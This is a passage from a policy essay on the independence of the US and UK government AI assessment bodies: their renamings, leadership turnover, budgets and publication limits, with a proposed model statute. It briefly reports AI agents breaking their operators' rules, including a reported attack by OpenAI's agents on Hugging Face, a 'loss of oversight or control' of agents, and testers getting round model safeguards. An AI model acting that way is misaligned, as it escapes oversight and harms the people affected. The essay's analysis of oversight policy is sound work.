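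The centre got its third name because of a wider order. In late September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", saying the new term better captured the technology's promise, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). For now, the two terms cover the same technologies in law, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The task list on the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follows the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

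The British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI assessors within four months of each other in 2025. The new names are weak evidence of politicization, since staff can test a model just as carefully under any name, but staff could infer from the announcements which findings their political leaders would welcome.

In Britain the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the institute's new name in a written statement of 24 February 2025 (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said it better reflected what the team had always worked on, which did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Other parts of his department dealt with those subjects. McKeon's headline described the announcement as dropping a focus on them. On Kyle's account the institute lost very little, but if McKeon was right, a minister narrowed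 its field without asking Parliament.

Kyle also widened the institute's work, adding a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and promising closer cooperation with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's scientists. He told Parliament that the government also had to consider that AI models might become dangerous without anyone misusing them. This was the most alarming topic, and a minister who wanted only reassuring research would probably have dropped it.

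The AI Security Institute's second upheaval came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and abolished its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 22 July the Cabinet Office announced that it would lead AI adoption across the civil service, and that it would take over AI strategy and the institute to help deliver this "step change". In November the institute still described itself on the government website as part of the Cabinet Office.

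The government's stated reason for the move was to use AI more, and it barely mentioned testing. Two days later the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) introduced a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, to transform public services and unlock growth. (This is a different body from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which grew into the institute.) The institute's staff, who look for dangers in AI models, now work in the same office around the Prime Minister as the new Taskforce's staff, who want civil servants to use those models.

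Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, responded by warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. His willingness to criticise a new Prime Minister's first big decision is a small sign of de facto independence. But his warning concerned Whitehall management, and a minister could dismiss it more easily than a bad test result. If the institute had had an act like the OBR's, Burnham could still have changed its parent department, but its duties and its leaders' terms would not have changed.

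### Directors and advisers

The US centre hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic, as its director in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. The publication Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. This explanation is not official, but it is consistent with the government's earlier treatment of the company. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the government had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

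A government could reasonably be wary of a director who used to work for one of the companies whose models he would test, but it would normally raise that concern before hiring him. If the centre had rules like the OBR's, officials would have needed a listed ground and the agreement of legislators to dismiss him, and the OBR's list does not include past employment.

Chris Fall led the centre next and resigned after some months. The head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November 2026. NIST lists Arvind Raman as its director, and he is also an under secretary in the Commerce Department. A senior member of the administration therefore runs the assessor while also running a measurement agency.

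By early November the centre had its third head since April. Argentina's central bank changed governors less often, about every 13 months, though one bad year is weak evidence of the centre's long-run turnover. An interim leader need not be timid, as Jason Jacques showed in Canada, but he had a legal right to government information and the law limited his time in the post. No law sets a deadline for appointing a director of the US centre.

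Transformer reported in July that, despite the leadership upheaval, the centre still had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. By November the Associated Press was reporting departures.

The British institute's leaders have changed more gently, but they have no visible security of tenure either. In September 2025 the institute took on an interim director who had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. A year later Jade Leung left her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI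 Taskforce, but it set no length for either role and listed no grounds for ending them.

Leung's two new posts conflict slightly. Suppose the institute finds a serious weakness in a model that the Taskforce plans to introduce in hospitals or tax offices. As the Taskforce's adviser, she can raise the problem within hours, without waiting for a report. But she also knows which ministerial launch the finding would disrupt, so she has some reason to hope it is minor. The officials who helped the interim OBR with its forecasts in 2010 while advising Osborne on the budget were in a similar position, and outsiders doubted the forecasts even though the officials were honest.

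Her case also shows how much the institute's influence depended on one person. Until September it had direct access to the Prime Minister because its chief technology officer was also his adviser. The Cabinet Office said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course" but did not promise that the person would come from the institute.

### Budgets that seem to disagree

Published comparisons put the British body's budget at six to ten times that of the American body. They differ mostly because they use different figures for the American budget.

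The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which it is spending over two years. Transformer put the centre's yearly funding at about $15 million by including half of the loan, while the Associated Press counted only the yearly grant.

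| Who compared them | US budget used | British budget as a multiple | British budget this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | About $15m | Almost 6 | A little under $90m |
| Associated Press | $10m | About 8 | About $80m |

A British budget of $85 million would fit both ratios, since it is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.5 times $10 million. At the exchange rate Raconteur used in July 2026, that is about £64 million a year. This is an estimate from rounded ratios, not an official figure, so it could easily be off by several million pounds.

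The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* is the outlier, putting the American budget at roughly one-tenth of the British one. With a $10 million American grant, that would make the British budget about $100 million. The federation was arguing for a much larger American centre, so it had a reason to prefer the starker contrast, but it may have rounded or used a different year. The ratio of six is the better guide to what the two bodies can spend this year, and the ratio of eight to what Congress provides regularly, since the loan will run out.

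Transformer also reported that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. With almost six times the funding, it has a little under twice as much money per employee, some of which presumably pays for computing.

Congress gave the American centre $10 million a year under both Biden and Trump, so the flat funding is not a reprisal. But inflation makes each payment worth a little less than the last, as with the OBR's flat cash budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. Members of both parties agreed with him, and a bill to give the centre a statute would also double its funding.

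The American budget depends on a yearly vote of Congress and the British one on ministers' goodwill, so neither is protected the way the National Audit Office's is. The 2023 promise to fund the UK AISI for the rest of the decade appeared in a paper from a department that no longer exists. Burnham's government may well honour the promise, but no institution can make it do so.

### What the US centre was allowed to publish

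In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government implemented an executive order that Trump had signed the week before. Under the order, developers could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

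That reason is plausible, because companies that hand over unreleased models will want to know what the government may reveal about them, and officials could sensibly hold back reports until they had settled the rules. But the White House did not make this argument in public. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials gave a different explanation, that the order assigned a new group work the centre was already doing.

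The push to silence the centre appears to have come from inside the administration, where several officials were competing to control the review of new models. Critics worry that the government is doing it as a favour to the technology industry, but the largest developers don't seem to have asked for it. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had called for a stronger centre a week before the reported instruction. Its rival Anthropic had also worked with the centre since the Biden years.

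The centre has published some work since the reported instruction. Transformer's statement that the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments is therefore a little too strong, as is the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 17 July, about five weeks after the reported instruction, the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model that staff had finished nine days earlier. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules, which the centre issued in October with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency.

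However, the centre stopped publishing test results for named models, which are different from general guidance for developers. In late November its web page still showed the July study as its latest assessment. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

The public evidence fits two explanations for why the centre's July assessment of GLM-5.2 was the one released after the June instruction. The first is political. The centre judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. An administration that wants to show America in the lead has no reason to suppress those findings. The second is that the instruction may have covered only models that American companies lend in confidence. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone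 can download it, so the centre had no confidential agreement with its developer to protect. The previous model on NIST's list, which the centre tested in April, was also Chinese and open-weight.

In May the Commerce Department also took down the part of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. The removal did not end the agreements, as far as anyone has reported, but it made it harder for outsiders to know which companies had agreed to what.

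### How the British institute has kept publishing

The British institute's findings have continued to come out, partly through AI companies' documents. The technical papers that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. Transformer noticed that they list none from the US centre. The American testers may have found flaws and reported them privately, since they also work with the intelligence agencies. But in the summer of 2026, the British institute was the only public source for what a government had learned about these models.

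Publication by this route depends on the developer, which decides what goes into its own document. The institute's stated mission is "to equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks of advanced AI, and it does not mention the public. The November 2026 letter to Burnham reached the public because he asked for it. The institute has a good record of publishing but no right to publish, and it has relied each time on the consent of a company or a minister.

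### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn of 2026 officials at the US centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke to the Associated Press anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. The Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI.

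Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could politicize decisions on issues ranging from cyberattacks to bioweapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, saw it as part of a wider pattern in which the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thought decisions that matter so much to the public should be explained publicly.

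Others thought that proximity to Trump could bring the centre influence and perhaps money, and the dispute over the export controls on Anthropic's models gives this view some support. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' technical capabilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But according to Transformer, the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access. The centre's arm's-length position mostly meant that the White House could ignore it.

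Direct access to the White House also exposes an assessor to pressure, because an official who can bring it a worrying result can also get a call about how to word it. Burnham published a notice when he moved his institute, so MPs know which minister to question. Congress would have no such notice of an informal request, and if the centre's staff changed a report after one, there might be no record of the conversation. MPs learned of the Treasury's 2014 drafting requests to the OBR only because officials had put them in emails.

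### Access by consent

Both bodies also depend on the companies they assess. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading developers, and the US centre's task list still includes voluntary agreements. A company that disliked a published finding could refuse access to its next model. Evaluators therefore have reason to please the developers that give them access as well as the government that pays them.

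Developers can also turn to private evaluation firms, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting. The companies can limit these firms' access and drop their services. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in comments to the Associated Press what role government testing would then have. The problem is worse for the British institute because the leading developers are American. No act of the British Parliament could prevent pressure like the White House's reported request that these developers withhold new models from British testers.

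### Two cases without a statute

| Protection | US centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | None; renamed in 2025 and 2026 | None; renamed in 2025 and moved in 2026 when its department closed |
| Security of tenure | Director removed after four days; successor resigned; acting head since | Interim director from 2025; vice-chair's post announced with no fixed term |
| Protected budget | $10m a year by yearly vote, plus a temporary loan | Perhaps $85m a year, on a ministerial promise |
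| Publication right | None; model reports reportedly paused from June 2026, with one released in July | None; findings still appear, with the consent of developers or ministers |

The clearest result is that an assessor can keep publishing without a statute. The British institute has done so for three years under three prime ministers from two parties, Sunak, Starmer and Burnham.

A statute would still add something. When Trump tried to dismiss McEntarfer and Cook in the same month, the president was the same but the law differed, which gave some idea of how much the law protects officials. Neither of the two AI assessors has a statute, and their governments differ, so comparing them shows how assessors fare under different politicians when nothing else restrains those politicians. The American centre's history points the same way, since its treatment changed between 2024 and 2026 while its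 legal status did not.

The British institute may also never have faced a government that badly wanted to stop a report. Its findings are mostly about foreign companies' products, so British ministers lose little when an American model has a flaw. Trump's advisers were dealing with companies whose success he treats as a national achievement, and a damaging report from his own Commerce Department would hurt them directly. Britain's ministers had also staked some of their standing abroad on AI safety, from Sunak's summit in 2023 to Burnham's plans for the G20, so alarming results were often useful to them.

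The two bodies also differ in size and in the other agencies around them. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director might publish little even if no one interfered with it. The US government has other agencies that can test models, and the White House may have thought it could do without this one. With only two cases and at least four large differences between them, nobody can say how much of the gap in their publishing records a statute would have closed.

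## Which protections AI assessors could borrow

Each protection exists somewhere in law, so we can work out what an official would have had to do to get around it during the American events of 2026, though we can't test how those events would have gone with a statute in place. Which protections suit an AI assessor depends on how closely its work resembles that of a central bank or a fiscal council, and Tucker's conditions for giving power to unelected experts help to settle that.

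### Tucker's conditions applied to AI

If a government created a body that could block the release of an AI model, much as a central bank can raise interest rates, Tucker would want legislators to state the body's goal clearly enough to check later whether the body had met it. British legislators could not do this yet. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the Commons business committee, developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

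Tucker would also want the public's preferences to be fairly settled. Few people want a chatbot to explain how to make nerve gas, but how much growth to give up for a lower risk is an open political question. The committee calculated that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A body that held back a model for six months would be deciding part of that question, and its decision would cost one company a great deal and benefit its rivals. Tucker leaves choices like these to elected politicians. It is also doubtful that the body's tools would work well enough, because testers can find a dangerous flaw but cannot show that none remain.

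AI does meet the condition that politicians struggle to keep their promises. A government can announce that it will stop any model that fails a safety test. But by the time a model fails, its developer has paid to train it, businesses are waiting for it, and a foreign rival may be about to release something similar. Approving the model with a few conditions will then look like the best option, and developers who expect this have less reason to spend money on safety early. This is the best argument for an AI regulator with a central bank's independence, and it may become persuasive once legislators can agree on what the regulator should aim for.

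A body that only tests AI models and reports the results avoids most of these difficulties. Its goal is an accurate result, which another laboratory can check by repeating the test. Ministers still decide how much risk to accept. A fiscal council is therefore the closer model for an AI assessor. Central banks are the better model in one respect, because they can already require private companies to hand over data.

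### Bills that would make the assessors permanent

H.R. 9363, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would establish the American centre by statute. The House Science Committee approved the bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, with technical changes. The centre would stay inside NIST and be renamed again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

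The draft of 16 June would keep the centre in place for a while but would not make it independent. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a qualified director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The director could publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". Developers would lend their models voluntarily, and the centre would need their consent to publish information they had provided. A company could argue that this covers the results of tests on a model it had lent. The Secretary, not the director, would write the yearly report to Congress.

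The bill also has a sunset clause, which would end the centre's legal basis five years after the bill became law. This reverses the usual advantage of a statute, because a government that disliked the centre could wait for the law to expire.

Obernolte's draft would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the 2026 grant. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still vote on the actual money each year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. FedScoop reported that his earlier draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), already included $100 million a year, but only for 2027 to 2029. That draft would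 also override many state AI laws, which would tie the centre's funding to a much more contentious debate.

Four senators from both parties had introduced another version in February, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would create a centre to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices". Its 17 listed functions include assessing AI systems, publishing security guidelines, and listing occupations that need more training. They do not include publishing test results for named models, and the centre could use only public or voluntarily provided information. The provisions that set up the centre and define its work do not give a director a fixed term.

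In Britain, peers tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the amendments tabled by 26 August. One by Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, would require digital service providers that rely on AI to follow guidance from the UK AISI as well as from the data protection regulator. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* lists three amendments from him on the institute's statutory powers, prompted by incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A body with a duty to issue guidance is harder to close, but the August amendment does not deal with who runs the institute or pays for it.

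Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, went much further. His new clause would let the institute set safety standards for some frontier models, inspect those models and order their suspension. But the powers would go to the institute "or any successor or replacement body designated by the Secretary of State", so a minister who disliked its decisions could name another body. The clause does not cover tenure, funding or publication. This is odd because he also proposed a separate cyber regulator in the same list, and required rules on its membership, funding and accountability to Parliament.

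The government tabled its own clause on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, described a narrower power in the opinion piece *Cyber security*, to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. The minister could not immediately give MPs an example of such an incident. Both writers describe a power for the government, and neither mentions new protection for the institute. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

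Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. In November the business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, with a new regulator distinct from the UK AISI. The ten gaps in SCL's summary include access to models, incident reporting and whistleblowers, but not the AISI's tenure, budget or right to publish. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious, saying a frontier AI regulator "may eventually be needed", and mentions giving ministers interim powers. Those powers would leave decisions with ministers, from whom an independent body is supposed to be free.

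The business committee is right to keep the regulator separate. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces a Lords debate, a peer complained that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models before launch and that Anthropic had released a model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. An amendment from Baroness Kidron would require the institute's approval before some AI products reached the British market. Such powers would put the institute under pressure over its decisions, in addition to the existing pressure over what it publishes. They would also give developers a reason to show it as little as possible.

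The American case for separating assessment from regulation is partly legal, because the *Slaughter* ruling may still allow some protections against dismissal for officials who only investigate and inform. H.R. 9363 would bar the centre from regulating anyone, which may disappoint people who want tougher rules but preserves the best legal argument for protecting the centre's director.

### The protections and the events of 2026

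A statute alone would have changed little. If Congress had fixed the centre's name and duties in law, Trump could not have formally renamed it in September without a new act. Officials reportedly argued in June that an executive order had passed the centre's work to another group, and a statute would have made that harder. H.R. 9363 would not have prevented the removal of Collin Burns after four days as director, or the pause in reports on AI models.

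A fixed term would not have protected Burns either, since McEntarfer had one and was still dismissed from the labour statistics bureau. He would have needed a rule allowing dismissal only for listed reasons. Officials would then have had to give him a charge, evidence and time to respond, as the courts required in Cook's case. They knew about his past job at Anthropic when they hired him, so they would have struggled to present it as misconduct. The rule would probably have delayed his removal by weeks or months, and might have prevented it.

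It is uncertain whether American courts would uphold such a rule for an official who works under a department head. Congress could not copy the OBR's other safeguard, which requires legislators to consent to a removal, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not take part in removing officials who carry out the law, except by impeachment.

A weaker rule would require the president to give Congress notice and reasons. Congress already requires 30 days' notice before a president removes an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A notice rule would therefore, at most, have made Burns's removal more public.

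Congress could protect the assessor's director from the White House by putting the assessor in the legislative branch, alongside the CBO. None of the three American bills described above does this. The arrangement would probably distance the staff from the intelligence agencies, whose knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks they need.

A rule on vacancies might have done more good than any of these. After Chris Fall resigned as director, a senior member of the administration took over as acting head. Congress could, at almost no cost, require a deputy from the career staff to take over instead and set a deadline for the Secretary to appoint a successor. A rule stronger than Canada's six-month limit on interim officers would let the deputy stay for a full term if the Secretary missed the deadline.

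A protected budget would not have helped much in 2026, because nobody cut the centre's funding. A five-year settlement agreed in 2024 would have locked in $10 million a year, which even the president's science adviser thought too low. The bigger risk is a future cut, for which there is an American precedent. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise both parties on science and technology. A new majority stopped its funding in 1995 and it closed within months, although the law that created it is still in force.

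Britain's institute has the opposite problem, since its funding is growing but depends on ministers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October 2026 budget would give it an additional £120 million. That is nearly twice the roughly £64 million it appears to spend in a year, though the report does not give the number of years the new money must cover. Ministers can leave that money out of the next budget. The National Audit Office writes its own budget estimate, which MPs then review, and the same arrangement would protect the institute better than a generous Chancellor does.

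The right to publish is the protection most relevant to the June instruction to stop reporting on AI models. Under H.R. 9363, an official could have told the director that publication was not "appropriate" that summer. Because the Secretary could dismiss the director at will, the director would have agreed or left, and nobody would have broken the law. If the law had required publication by a fixed date, officials would have had to let the reports appear or order an illegal delay. Members of Congress, who began asking about the missing reports in August, could have pointed to any such delay as a breach.

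Two other events call for rules beyond the four protections. In the autumn, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. No law can prevent informal contact, but a public register of contacts would have revealed the arrangement without an anonymous source. The register would have to cover ordinary officials, which the OBR's log did not do in 2014.

The other event was the dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models, in which the centre's tests seem to have had little effect. A clause in H.R. 9363 would be useful here because it would include the director in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies. Requiring the government to respond publicly to the centre's findings, as the EU's fiscal directive does for fiscal councils, would have done a little more. The White House could still have ignored the tests, but it would have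 had to explain why.

### A duty to publish, with a narrow exception

An AI assessor needs a security exception to its duty to publish, but a loosely worded one would let ministers block any report. For example, one of the government's amendments to the British cyber bill would require ministers to publish notice of certain security orders, but let them leave out anything they considered contrary to national security or likely to harm a company's interests "to an unreasonable degree". The minister alone would decide what to omit, and the omission could be permanent.

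A narrower clause for an AI assessor could read as follows:

1. The institute must publish a report on every model it tests, within 30 days of the model's release or of the end of the tests, whichever is later, and always within six months of the end of the tests.
2. Every report must name the model and its developer, describe the tests in general terms and give the main findings.
3. The director may leave out a detail only if publishing it would be reasonably likely to help someone cause serious harm, or would reveal how the developer built the model.
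4. A minister may order the director to leave out a further detail only on grounds of national security, in writing and with reasons.
5. The order lapses after 28 days unless a committee of legislators with access to secret material approves it, for up to six months at a time.
6. Within seven days of any omission or order, the director must notify the legislature which report it affects, who made the decision and when it ends.

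Most of this has a precedent. The Treasury's emergency orders to the Bank of England lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them, and another government amendment to the British cyber bill sets the same limit for urgent regulations. The seven-day deadline comes from a proposed clause that would require ministers to report to Parliament within a week of using emergency powers to shut down AI systems. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies and can see secret material, could review the orders, as could the intelligence committees in Congress.

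If testers found that a model gave nearly complete instructions for making a toxin in 7 of 20 attempts, the institute would publish the model's name, the 7 in 20 result, and the fact that the test concerned toxins. It would leave out the questions that got past the safeguards and the model's answers. Readers would learn how serious the problem is, with the small risk that an attacker would learn the model is worth trying. Sometimes the director would have to delay even the main finding until the developer had fixed the flaw, and the 30 days are meant to allow for that. They should also be long enough to write the report, since the American centre published its July study of GLM-5.2 nine days after staff finished it.

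This clause would not have allowed the June pause. Officials wanted to hold back whole reports while they settled the rules for a new programme, and that is not a national security reason to remove a particular detail. They could have invented such a reason, and courts are usually reluctant to question national security claims. But they would have had to invent one for each detail and persuade a committee within 28 days, and Congress would have known a week after the first order.

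Developers should see a draft shortly before publication, as the Treasury sees some OBR reports, so that they can correct factual errors. The institute should then publish the developers' requests alongside the report. The Treasury might not have sent the OBR its suggestions about the phrase "steep cuts" in 2014 if officials had expected them to be published.

### A right to examine private models

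A duty to publish has little value if developers can refuse to be tested. Both American bills rely on voluntary cooperation. The business committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten gaps, and it wants developers of high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access".

To be useful, such a right would have to give testers several things that companies can now refuse. Testers need the model before its release, with enough time to examine it. They also need the developer's own test results and incident reports, and a version of the model without its safeguards, because a test of the finished product may show only that the safeguards worked at the time. The law would have to require developers to give notice of a release and, unlike the OBR's act, set a penalty for refusing access. The new regulator would be the natural body to impose the penalty,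 so that the assessor would not have to fine companies whose engineers it works with every day.

Deciding which companies the right covers is a political choice. H.R. 9363 would let the centre's director define a "covered frontier system", and Lord Clement-Jones would let ministers set the criteria. A minister could then exempt a favoured company by changing the criteria. It would be safer for the legislature to define the class of companies broadly and for the assessor to keep the list up to date, giving reasons for each addition and removal.

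A British law would have limited reach because the leading developers are American. Parliament can require a company that sells its models in Britain to submit them for testing. But if the White House told the company to refuse, it would probably follow the US government, which controls its exports. The company might also delay its British launch. The UK AISI's access in October seems to have depended on diplomacy. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that AISI scientists were testing the latest models after work with developers and the US government, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* noted that the institute had "once again" received them before release.

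The same announcement disappointed Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. She told ITPro that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". An obligation would at least change the starting point of the negotiations, because refusing access would be illegal, whereas today companies grant it voluntarily. A treaty or an agreement with Washington would still be needed.

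### Costs and objections

The OBR's experience suggests that a duty to publish need not stop ministers from confiding in an assessor. Chancellors show the OBR their secret tax plans before every budget, and it publishes only the forecast. An AI assessor could likewise keep its advice to ministers private and publish its test results, and it could brief them within hours of a finding, well before the report was due. The harder problem is that a government could take its most sensitive tests to an intelligence agency, which would have no duty to publish. A statute for the assessor cannot force a government to use it, so this would be legal, just as it was legal for Kwarteng to announce his tax cuts without a forecast.

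Another worry is that unelected testers would gain power over a major industry. The OBR became very influential without any formal power, and a company could lose billions in value if an assessor reported that its model helps to make weapons. A minister should still be able to set the assessor's priorities, as Peter Kyle did over bias, but should do so in a published letter, as Chancellors do with the inflation target. The minister could request tests but not forbid them.

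An assessor that gains independence from ministers should also have to explain itself more to MPs, and the present arrangement does not guarantee this. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September because its July request for a meeting had not been confirmed until that week. A law could require the director to appear before the committee twice a year.

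Evaluators also depend on developers for staff. The people who best understand how to break a frontier model have usually worked at the company that built it or at a rival, and many will want to go back. A ban on hiring from developers would have excluded Burns and former OpenAI employee Paul Christiano. A better rule would bar new employees from working on a former employer's models for two years and require all staff to disclose their financial interests publicly. Because only a handful of companies build such models, this rule might leave a small team with too few people to test a particular one.

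Pay makes this worse. H.R. 9363 would let the Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's, a little under $300,000 a year. Fifteen experts at the maximum salary would cost about $4.5 million a year, less than a quarter of the proposed budget. Obernolte tried to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too. Leading AI companies can pay several times as much, so the centre would still rely on people who value the work itself. Few experts will give up a high salary for a job that could end in four days, so a more secure institution might find it easier to recruit them.

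A larger budget could come from a levy on developers, like the one the Bank of England collects from banks. A levy would free the assessor from yearly budget votes but might make it look dependent on the industry. That risk is smaller if the law fixes how much each company owes, because a company could not then threaten to stop paying after a bad report, as it can with a private testing firm.

The hardest objection is that nobody can score an AI assessor as economists score a forecaster. An independent body that is persistently alarmist or complacent may be worse than one that a minister can correct. Part of the answer is to estimate how many flaws the tests miss. Suppose two teams examine the same model separately. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so it probably found about half of all flaws,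 which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so they missed around 4. The number missed is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other, but the estimate gives outsiders some idea of how thorough the testing was.

The assessor could also publish predictions that come due quickly, such as a 50% chance that outsiders will break a model's safeguards within three months. If it made 40 such predictions a year, chance alone would move the share that came true by about 8 percentage points in either direction. An observer could detect an exaggeration of about 16 points after one year and about 8 points after four. These figures assume that the events are independent, which would not hold if one new technique broke every model in the same week, much as the 2008 crisis upset many budget forecasts at once. The method would reveal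 little about the rarest and worst outcomes, which are the main reason for having an assessor.

### A model statute

The statute below is for Britain, where legislators may take part in appointments and dismissals, and "the committee" in it means a committee of MPs. An American version would have to replace the committee's veto over dismissals with notice to Congress, unless Congress put the body in the legislative branch.

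| Clause | Provision | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | The institute is a legal person outside any department, and only an act of Parliament can close it | OBR |
| 2. Task | It tests advanced AI models and reports on their risks. Ministers may set priorities in a published letter but may not direct its methods or findings | OBR; Bank of England for the letter |
| 3. No enforcement | It may not license, fine or halt anyone. A separate regulator does that | Fiscal councils; the business committee's plan |
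| 4. Leaders | Three members lead it, each for a single seven-year term, with staggered end dates. The minister appoints them with the committee's consent | OBR for consent; National Audit Office for the single term |
| 5. Dismissal | The minister may dismiss a member only for listed reasons, after a hearing and with the committee's consent | OBR; *Trump v. Cook* for the hearing |
| 6. Vacancies | The other members carry on. If the minister nominates nobody within three months, the committee may choose | OBR for the first rule; the second is new |
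| 7. Money | The institute writes a five-year estimate, which MPs review and the Treasury may only comment on | National Audit Office |
| 8. Publication | It publishes a report on every model it tests, subject to the six-part clause above | OBR for the duty; Bank of England for the 28-day limit |
| 9. Access | Developers of listed models must submit them before release, with and without safeguards. Departments must hand over relevant information | Central banks; OBR for departments |
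| 10. Contacts | It publishes every request from a minister, official or developer to change a report | OBR's log of contacts, extended |
| 11. Response | The government must answer each serious finding in public within 60 days | EU fiscal directive |
| 12. Staff | It sets its own pay. New staff may not test a former employer's models for two years | H.R. 9363 for pay; the second rule is new |
| 13. Review | It publishes a yearly record of its predictions and missed flaws, and outsiders review its work every five years | OBR |
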